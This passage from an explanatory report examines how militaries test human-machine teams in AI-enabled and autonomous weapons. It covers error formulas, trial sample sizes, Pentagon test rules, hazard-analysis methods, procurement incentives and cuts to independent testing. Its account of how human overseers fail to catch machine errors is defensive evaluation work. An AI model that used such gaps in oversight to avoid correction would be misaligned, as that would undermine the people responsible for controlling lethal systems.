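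But selection and training have limits. Puscas reports that some people are better than others at sustained watching, but even they make more errors the longer they watch. The advantage gained from selection and training also shrinks when a war is going badly. The fictional drone operator belongs to a professional force with doctrine and instructors, yet she was taking the autonomous function into combat for only the third time and had less practice with it than a motorist has in the second week with a new car.

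## Why are human-machine teams hard to test?

Trials could show how much practice a drone operator needs and whether she would notice that the tracker had switched to another vehicle. Testers would have to judge her and the drone together, but makers usually quote the algorithm's reliability, which covers only the drone. At the Seoul session, Helmer and colleagues gave an example of how this figure can be misleading. An algorithm that is right 95% of the time but makes mistakes that people struggle to fix may do worse in service than one that is right 90% of the time and works better with its users.

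A short formula shows how this can happen:

team error = (1 − r)(1 − c) + r·w

Here r is the algorithm's reliability, c is the share of its errors that people catch, and w is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. The first term covers machine errors that people miss, and the second covers errors that people add. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases with invented values.

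| | More reliable algorithm | Less reliable algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (r) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Share of errors people catch (c) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of correct outputs people overrule (w) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Machine errors in 1,000 cases | 50 | 100 |
| Errors people miss | 40 | 20 |
| Errors people add | 9.5 | 9 |
| Team error | 4.95% | 2.9% |

The people working with the more reliable algorithm remove ten errors and add almost as many, so their team does only slightly better than the algorithm would alone. If they overruled 2% of correct outputs instead of 1%, the team's error rate would be 5.9%, and the army would do better without them. If they still overruled 1% but caught more than 61% of the algorithm's errors, their team would make fewer errors than the other team. A better display might achieve that more cheaply than a better algorithm.

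People reduce errors only when they fix more of a machine's wrong outputs than they overrule correct ones, which becomes harder as the machine improves. If an algorithm is right 99% of the time, people who fix 80% of its errors still make the results worse if they overrule more than about 0.8% of its correct outputs.

Testers rarely measure how often people catch a machine's errors or how often they overrule it when it is right. Helmer and colleagues report that many designs assume a person will step in to fix the machine's errors, and that testers do not effectively check this assumption. They add that designs often ignore the possibility that people will overrule a correct machine. The West Point experiment described earlier did measure both, but its 44% figure for rejected correct advice is probably much too high. Even at a tenth of that rate, cadets with a 95% reliable adviser would cause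 about ten times as many errors by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice.

Both c and w also change during a mission. If the operators of the less reliable system catch 80% of its errors when rested but only 40% at the end of a long night, the team's error rate rises from 2.9% to 6.9% with the same software. A faster tempo or a long run of correct outputs can also lower c, while a few conspicuous failures may raise w by making people overrule the machine too often. Testers therefore have to record how tired, rushed and trusting the participants were, as well as how well they performed.

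The formula gives the same weight to a missed tank and an attack on an ambulance, so testers should count the most serious errors separately. Another limitation is that it assumes a person who catches an error replaces it with the right answer.

### What thirty trials can show

Testers can run an algorithm on a million stored images, but Helmer and colleagues expect that most systems will get tens of human participants at best. Suppose 30 operators each fly one simulated attack and nobody makes a serious mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 clean flights is (1 − p)³⁰. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

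(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

Thirty failure-free flights are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 failure-free flights, or 473 flights if one of them fails. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free flights.

Measuring c is harder, because people can catch an error only when the machine makes one. At 95% reliability, 300 flights will include about 15 machine errors. If operators catch 12 of them, the best estimate of c is 80%, but the true value could plausibly be between 52% and 96%. If w is 1%, the team's error rate could then be between 1.2% and 3.4%.

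A realistic trial produces too few machine errors to measure how well operators catch them, so testers can plant more. If the machine is wrong half the time, 300 flights give operators 150 chances to catch an error. But frequent errors may keep operators alert, as with the West Point cadets, so they may catch a far larger share than they would in service.

Having each of the 30 operators fly ten times also produces 300 flights, but these are not independent, because someone who misreads the mode display once is likely to misread it again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar each person's results are across trials. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 flights provide only about as much information as 107 independent ones. An operator can also be surprised by a particular failure only once, whereas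 an algorithm can be tested on the same image a thousand times without earlier tests affecting later ones.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and teammates could easily combine into billions or trillions of different conditions. Testers could estimate an average failure rate without trying them all, by using a random sample of realistic missions, but nobody knows the mix of missions in the next war, and an enemy will try to create the conditions in which the system fails.

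Most of these difficulties predate AI. Helmer told the Seoul session that the basic purpose of testing has not changed and that many of the same problems already exist with older systems. Operators regularly use equipment without AI in ways its designers did not expect. AI makes testing harder because developers need many more test cases than for a simpler machine, and human participants cannot supply them.

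### Where more evidence could come from

A program that simulated the operator could fly a million attacks, which would solve the problem of too few trials. Helmer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this was highly desirable but that nobody could yet do it in a validated way. The programmer has to give the simulated operator a value for c, the share of errors the operator catches. If the programmer assumes 80%, a million flights will only reproduce that assumption.

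Simulation is still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. If the mission succeeds whether c is 0.4 or 0.9, testers can use their few human participants to study other questions. The National Academies committee called for research on models that predict how human-AI teams perform, and for testbeds to support evaluation. Testers would still have to check the predictions in trials with real people.

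Earlier trials would make better use of the available participants, though they would not add many. Testers traditionally bring in users late in development, when changes are difficult. Testing a rough prototype with ten operators can reveal that nobody understands the mode display while it is still easy to redraw. Such a test cannot establish the final error rate, because the finished tracker may be more reliable than the prototype, and people may check it less.

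The European Defence Agency working group's white paper describes six phases in sequence: setting requirements, gathering data and training the model, testing in simulation, field trials and live exercises, refinement, and final validation. The final validation makes sense because refinement changes the system that soldiers tried in the field. But none of the six stated objectives mentions the people who will use the system. The paper also warns that designers frequently use a person as the main backup, so a programme could complete all six phases without testing that backup.

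Monitoring systems in service could supply much larger samples. A unit that used a system 100 times a day would pass 299 uses in three days. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends continuous monitoring and further testing after fielding, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It also recommends red teams, groups that deliberately try to make the fielded system fail.

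But a log shows only that an operator accepted a recommendation, and someone else has to find out whether she was right. The fictional drone operator learned the result of her attack because another aircraft was observing. Without that aircraft, the log would have included her flight as another use but provided no information about the error rate. With monitoring, people also discover some failures only after they have killed someone. Monitoring therefore works best for systems whose results people can check and whose mistakes they can reverse, such as software that plans maintenance.

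Retesting after each update keeps the evidence current, but tests with operators are harder to repeat. A computer can rerun the image tests overnight, whereas the operators have to come back. Testers should not skip the operator tests even when the new version is more accurate, because the team can still make more errors. Suppose an update raises reliability from 90% to 95%, and operators relax and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. With w unchanged at 1%, the formula gives a team error rate of 3.95%, up from 2.9%.

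If a system keeps learning in the field, its test results describe only how it behaved when it was tested. In one example from the Department of Defense guidebook, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its driver or supervisor might barely notice the change until the vehicle won't cross a dirt road.

### What US guidance requires

While there is still time to change a system, developmental testers check whether it does what its designers intended. Operational testers check whether military units can use it successfully in realistic conditions. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks add the detail.

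The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies them to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Evaluators must also examine:

- whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected limits
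- whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission
- whether their instructions and other resources let them operate and maintain the system properly

The second item is close to c, and the third covers the documents that operators depend on. None of the manual's measures explicitly covers how often people overrule correct outputs, although a tester could include this under teaming. The manual also makes model cards and data cards, which civilian developers write voluntarily, a compulsory part of the test strategy for these programmes. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see.

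The manual also requires a programme to plan how it will monitor the system after fielding, set criteria that trigger new tests, and list the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as the system and the threat change. The written requirements are strong, but like Directive 3000.09 the manual sets no pass mark. It doesn't specify a minimum number of users or an acceptable rate of missed errors. The work also needs skilled testers, and the Pentagon has cut its operational test office.

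The December 2024 text does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department plans to extend it when test procedures for those technologies mature. The autonomous-systems guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so neither document would cover an intelligence analyst's chatbot like the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship.

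A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more broadly. The outline that Jordan and Sparrow presented lists development, data, synthetic data, how much of a model testers can see, and how forces intend to use it. The outline has no separate heading for human-machine teams, though the last topic could include them.

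The autonomous-systems guidebook describes human-factors solutions for teaming, "such as oversight, teammate interfaces, and even documentation", as immature for the department's autonomous systems and difficult to borrow from commercial fields. It lists this among other challenges and gives no supporting data. The people who wrote it work on testing, so they see the problems that reach testers and may see less of the routine practice that works. Still, they have no obvious reason to exaggerate weaknesses in their own department's methods. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's developmental test office, also describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

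The guidebook's advice depends on the person's role. If she is in the loop, testers should focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. If she is on the loop, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she responds effectively. If she is out of the loop, they should check that the machine stays within the intent she set beforehand. The fictional drone shifts between all three roles for the person in a single flight, so it would need all three kinds of test.

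What to measure is less clear. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that reaction time and accuracy may not be enough, and that questionnaires alone are insufficient. It advises testers to use established measures of situation awareness and role clarity, but its summary says the department's models and measures for teams are neither comprehensive nor mature. Both can be true if the established measures work for one person but do not show whether a team is sharing the right information. For example, a tester could find that the operator and her teammate each understand their own screen, and still miss that neither knows the drone has switched vehicles.

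### Mapping two decision loops

Analysts can look for such failures before anyone has built a system to test. Ben Larwood, Oliver Sutton and Callum Cockburn, of the engineering company Synoptix, propose a method for this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025). "Left shifting" means moving work earlier in a project.

Larwood and colleagues treat the person and the machine as each running a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. LaMonica and colleagues paired two such loops in 2022 to study teams in military aviation command. The loops may run at very different speeds, and they connect wherever one side passes information to the other. Larwood and colleagues add a procedure for finding what can go wrong at those connections. Their example is a fictional airport where software recommends how to fit an unplanned landing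 into the schedule.

1. The analyst draws the activity as a diagram with separate lanes for the controller and the software, showing what each does and in what order.
2. She marks every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. One such arrow runs from the software's recommended landing sequence to the controller who reads it.
3. She checks each crossing against a standard list of failures. One is that the person cannot understand the output in time.
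4. She rewrites the failure for this particular system. Here, the controller cannot make sense of the recommended sequence, or needs too long to work it out.
5. She follows the failure backwards to its causes and forwards to its effects.

In the example, the software might produce a confusing sequence because the traffic is near the limit of what the software was designed for, or because small changes in the data keep altering its answer. After several such recommendations, the controller may ignore new ones without reading them, which is disuse, or accept a sequence he doesn't understand, which is misuse. The same failure at one crossing can therefore lower c or raise w, depending on how he reacts.

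For step 3, Larwood and colleagues offer two "lenses", or sets of questions. The first compares how people use the machine's output with how its designer meant them to use it. The second has six questions about the machine's behaviour. The table puts these six in plainer words and adds invented examples for the fictional drone.

| Quality | Question | Possible failure in the drone |
|---|---|---|
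| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | The tracker outlines a tractor as an armoured carrier |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | It makes this mistake mainly with green tractors |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | The same video produces two different targets |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A little dust makes the outline jump to another vehicle |
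| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubt and report it? | The outline looks equally firm when the tracker is guessing |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the design limits? | At dusk the tracker fails without warning |

The questions are useful because they lead to different remedies. If the outline jumps in dust, the designer could require the tracker to hold its choice for half a second before changing it. That would not fix the problem with the tractor, which requires better training data. Larwood and colleagues also suggest warning users when the system nears the edge of its operating envelope, though they accept that the system may have trouble detecting the edge. They also propose monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which could reveal a reviewer who has stopped checking.

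The method has no reported field trial. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. But the airport's software is invented, so the example cannot show that the analysis would have helped. Larwood and colleagues concentrate on steps 2 to 4. They offer no fixed procedure for tracing causes and effects, and they don't report whether two analysts would find the same failures. They present the method as an addition to ordinary human-factors and safety work. The method produces a list without probabilities, so it cannot supply a value for c or w.

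System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an older method of the same general kind, has been through a more demanding trial. The analyst starts by identifying the losses people want to avoid, such as a crash, and maps who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. The last step is to work out what could lead to each dangerous case.

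The Department of Defense guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but had not yet begun its flight tests. The experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues concerned the handover between person and machine. The handover procedures were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe might not have done so.

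This is better evidence than the airport example, because the aircraft was real and the ordinary reviews had missed the problems. It does not show how many of the 50 problems would have caused an accident, and according to the guidebook, results vary with the skill of the analysts. The team also did not compare STPA with another method, so a second ordinary review might have found some of the same problems.

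Either kind of analysis can help testers decide how to use 30 operators. They could make the drone's outline jump to another vehicle just before each operator confirms the target, once per person and without warning, instead of running 30 routine flights. If 12 of the 30 confirmed the wrong vehicle, the testers would know that the display is unsafe, and the designers could change it before another 30 people tried it. The testers would not learn how often dust causes such a jump, but they could measure that with recorded video and no operators.

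## Why does human-factors work come late in defence programmes?

If 12 of 30 operators confirm the wrong vehicle in a trial, the designers can change the display, provided the trial was funded while the display was still being designed. Human-systems integration aims to secure that funding by including human-factors work in every stage of procurement. The table follows a typical programme, though the details differ between countries and services.

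| Stage | Human-factors work that belongs there | Who usually pays | How it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Study the job, and state what users must be able to do and how fast | The service that wants the system | The service specifies range, speed and payload, and assumes a competent operator |
| Contract | Make task analysis and user trials paid work | The programme office | The buyer omits the human-engineering standard or keeps only parts of it |
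| Design | Divide tasks between person and machine, and try prototypes with users | The supplier, out of the contract price | The schedule slips, and the supplier cuts user trials to recover time |
| Operational test | Have ordinary soldiers use the finished system in realistic conditions | The service and the central test office | Few users take part, and the design is already fixed |
| Fielding and updates | Record errors, and retest people after each change | The units and the support budget | Nobody has budgeted for a retest, so operators get a release note |

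Omissions at the first stage, when requirements are written, do the most damage. If the requirements do not mention that an operator must notice a lost target, the supplier has no reason to include that work in its price, and the testers have no criterion to apply.

Developers who are confident in a system's autonomy can leave its users out of the requirement altogether. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues draw on twenty interviews with people in the UK Ministry of Defence and industry. They report that developers of autonomous ships, cars and other systems commonly began by assuming that nobody would need manual control. Many left out the controls, the displays and even the life support, then had to retrofit them or abandon their trials. Anonymous interviews can't establish how often this happened, but they show how a wrong assumption at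 the start of a programme can lead to rebuilding near the end.

US audit evidence points the same way. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compared the Pentagon's test policies with four good practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, largely lacked these practices. These two routes account for most weapons spending. The policies for software and urgent needs came closer to including the practices. The middle tier is also a fast route, so a programme's speed does not determine whether its rules involve users early.

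GAO made 13 recommendations, including formal agreements with end users, according to ExecutiveGov. Eight months later, the department and the services had addressed none of them, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The audit is only indirect evidence about human-systems integration, because GAO examined policies on testing in general, and a good programme manager can involve users without a policy requiring it.

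### Why a design fault becomes a paragraph in the manual

Suppose a drone's controller has its autonomous-mode switch beside the button that saves video, and tired operators sometimes press the wrong one. (The figures here are invented.) While the controller is still a drawing, a designer can move the switch in an afternoon. Once the factory has made 10,000 controllers, a refit at $60 each costs $600,000, and military units have to give up their controllers for weeks. Adding a warning to the manual and ten minutes to the training instead costs the programme almost nothing.

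Choosing a warning instead of a refit makes sense for a programme manager's budget but may be expensive for the army. If the warning takes ten minutes of each operator's time, 10,000 operators spend almost 1,700 hours on it, and every new intake adds more. The units supply those hours, while the programme office would pay for the refit. Any accident may come years later, when the manager has moved to another job.

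The warning also leaves the switch where it was, so every operator has to remember the warning, even one who is frightened and has not slept. The B-17 pilots confused their levers although they had learned which was which.

Late fixes aren't always expensive. Chapanis needed only a small wheel and a wedge, and a software company can send a redesigned display to 10,000 controllers overnight. Changes to autonomous systems should therefore be easier to deliver than changes to older equipment, but someone still has to check that operators make fewer mistakes with the new display, and people who learned the old one have habits to unlearn.

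### What buyers can demand from suppliers

A supplier controls its algorithm, so it can promise that the algorithm will be right on 95% of a set of stored images. It is harder to promise that soldiers will catch 80% of the remaining errors, because the army selects the soldiers, trains them and decides how much they sleep. A supplier paid for the team's performance would therefore bear the risk of poor training. Contracts that pay for the algorithm's performance alone are much easier to write and enforce, so buyers have a reason to prefer them even when they know that the army will bear the risk of a poor display.

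A joint trial would divide the risk more fairly. The army would provide ordinary operators trained to an agreed standard, the supplier would provide the system, and the contract would state who pays to correct each kind of fault.

Such a trial needs people who can design it. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of UK policy, Krause (2021) expected operators to need extensive training and warned that the armed forces would have to compete with private employers for talent. Krause also found too little research on how far troops trust these systems. Spayne and colleagues add that judging a model's training data takes data scientists, whom military training organisations do not have. These findings make a shortage of human-factors specialists likely, but neither source reports how many there are.

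The specialists also need to see how the model fails. A designer who wants to warn operators about dust has to know whether the tracker loses the vehicle gradually or jumps to another without warning, but the supplier may treat recordings of these failures as a trade secret. The US AI strategy of January 2026, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, helps in part by directing programme managers to insist on modular designs, documented well enough that another company can connect its own parts without the main contractor. An army could then replace a bad display without replacing the drone. But the documentation need only explain how to put the tracker's outline on a screen, and could leave out when the outline is likely to be wrong.

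### Who accepts the risk when a machine learns?

British forces make named people, called duty holders, responsible for risks to life. The system grew out of Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Senior duty holders may accept more serious risks than junior ones, but all must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable.

Below them in the Royal Navy, according to Spayne and colleagues, two separate groups supply the evidence. Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a machine is "safe to operate". Training authorities prepare the crew to "operate safely", and commanding officers make sure the crew does so. Civilian motoring is divided in the same way, with an inspector certifying the car and an examiner licensing the driver.

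This works well for a machine that behaves in service as it did in its tests. A learning system's behaviour depends partly on its training data, much as a sailor's depends on schooling. Training authorities know how to examine sailors but not data sets, and equipment authorities cannot assess such a system with their usual method of certifying software.

Suppose a drone's tracking software is updated. The equipment certificate still looks valid because the airframe hasn't changed, and the operator's qualification still looks valid because she passed her course. But she may catch fewer errors with the new version than she did with the old one, and neither document covers that.

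Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". The process would start with a go/no-go review of whether the job needs autonomy at all. A system would then receive interim approval for particular surroundings and earn full approval through a long record of consistent behaviour. It could lose full approval at any time. These are preliminary conclusions from Royal Navy-funded doctoral research, and the researchers were still testing the model through interviews when they wrote.

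A third certificate would cover the machine's decisions, but it might also create another gap between certificates. For example, if an operator stops checking because the tracker has improved, the fault is not in the hull, the training course or the model. The proposal sets requirements for operators, so it could cover this case if one duty holder had to sign for the operator and the machine together, and sign again after an update.

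In 2024 Spayne and colleagues judged that buying autonomous systems as the norm was not yet viable because assurance was so difficult and expensive. American policy has since moved towards making such purchases the norm.

### Speed as a rule

The January 2026 strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the areas where staff must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The requirement to plan an evaluation of human-machine teaming comes from a department manual rather than statute, so the board could presumably waive it. The memorandum doesn't establish that the board has done so.

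Department of War officials must also arrange for the newest commercial AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and treat this as a primary criterion when buying models. A team that already had operators, scenarios and scoring rules could run a small trial of a new chatbot in that time. A team without these could hardly assemble them, run the trial and correct the faults before the deadline. To keep this pace, the department would need a standing panel of users paid to try each new version.

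Human-factors specialists should welcome other parts of the strategy. It calls for putting AI in operators' hands, gathering their feedback "within days not years" and updating the software quickly, which is close to what GAO recommended. But one of its main projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with leading technology companies. Elite troops don't represent ordinary soldiers well, because ordinary soldiers may be less practised and have other duties.

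The choice of measures is a bigger concern. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and on its effect on missions. Usage is easy to count, but it also rises when people accept whatever the software recommends. The analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship would have added two uses to the total. A measure of mission effect could correct for this, but only if it subtracts the harm from wrong outputs.

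### A smaller test office

Operational testing is the last scheduled chance to find out that ordinary soldiers can't use a system. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee this testing independently of the services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office previously had 94 people and quotes Hegseth as saying that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons.

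GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. (The congressional letter starts from 126, so the size of the cut depends on which posts one counts.) The recovery varied by area, with cyber assessment back to nine of its ten posts and land and expeditionary warfare at five of 19.

The office also reduced the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Each civilian post now covers about 3.8 programmes, compared with 3.0 before the cuts. With the old list, the figure would be 5.9. The workload per person looks almost normal mainly because the office oversees 92 fewer programmes.

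The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. These officers have an interest in defending their office, but they are also well placed to notice what it misses. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It had also interrupted access to test data for about two months because the contract for managing the data stopped.

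The middle tier suits systems that a service wants quickly. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO figures in the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. The letter also complains that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Without those reports, outside designers have one fewer way to learn from other programmes' mistakes.

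These figures don't separate human-factors evaluation from other work, so it may have survived better or worse than the rest. But an officer who covers an unfamiliar kind of weapon is more likely to check whether it hit the target than whether its operator understood what it was doing.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to spread drones and robots through the US forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026) describes his approach, which he calls "warfighting acquisition". Operators will work directly with companies in short cycles, and more of the money and decisions will move towards frontline units. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

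In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the team's leaders said that performance in competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems expand. They also said that commanders must be able to use a system in combat before anyone declares it ready. This test is better than a contract that specifies only an algorithm's accuracy, because an exercise score reflects the soldiers' mistakes as well as the machine's. But it reflects only the mistakes that somebody records. If the judges count destroyed vehicles without checking which vehicle each operator meant to attack, they will count a lucky hit on the wrong one as a success.

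The plan could also produce better operators. The project's 30 November memorandum set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on career fields in robotics (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A specialist who flies every week would have far more practice than the operator who took her drone's autonomous function into combat for the third time.

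Independent testing is harder to preserve. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. The people who can fix faults would learn of them sooner, but they would also be judging systems they had helped to choose, at a time when the central test office has fewer staff to check their judgement.

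The command is still a plan. The November memorandum sets targets of 7 January for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. According to Vincent, a command of this kind requires legislation, but according to The National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. Even then, the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and the command's special budget and buying powers may require legislation. Support in Congress looked doubtful in early December, according to the Defense Daily headline *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

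### What rapid revision catches in Ukraine

Hegseth told his audience that Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, not the merit of any one drone. Ukrainian units and manufacturers revise equipment within weeks of operators' reports. If an operator reports that she can't work a switch in winter gloves, the maker can enlarge it in the next batch and ask her to try again.

When real users do real tasks in conditions no laboratory would reproduce, and the design can still change, that is human-factors practice, whether or not anyone involved calls it that. Many formal programmes document their work better but have much less contact with their users.

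Delays in fielding equipment also kill people. The Cipher Brief reports that evacuating wounded soldiers in Ukraine now takes 24 to 72 hours. It also reports that in late 2025 remotely controlled armed robots, reloaded every 48 hours, held frontline positions for 45 days. A two-year study might have made those robots easier to use, but soldiers would have had to hold the positions in the meantime.

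The loop works best on faults that are common, obvious and survivable. Suppose a unit flies 50 attacks a day, and its operators open the wrong menu in one flight out of ten. They will meet the fault five times a day and complain about it by evening. Now suppose that once in 5,000 flights, after a brief loss of picture, the tracker settles on a friendly vehicle. The unit can expect this once every 100 days. If the maker replaces the software every three weeks, there is only about a 19% chance that the error will occur in that unit before the version disappears. (These rates are invented.)

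With 100 such units, the army would see the error about once a day. Each unit would see it three or four times a year and might blame jamming. A large force flies enough to discover rare errors, but only if it pools the reports, keeps the recordings and pays somebody to look for the pattern. Small trials are very unlikely to encounter an error this rare by chance.

Some errors are so serious that they should be fixed without waiting for a second report. Keating recounts that Palantir changed Maven after the strike on the school in Minab. The system improved through use, but only after more than 150 people had died.

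Rapid revision can also remove a safeguard. The fictional drone asks its operator to confirm the mode and then the target. The second confirmation is irritating under fire, and several operators might reasonably ask the maker to drop it. The next version would be faster, but it might be months before anyone noticed that the confirmation had been preventing a rare mistake. Makers and units could agree on a short list of features that no one may remove without a trial.

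The trial need not slow the cycle much. Operators resting behind the front could spend an afternoon testing each new version in a simulator, while an instructor introduces rare errors that a unit in combat might not encounter for months.
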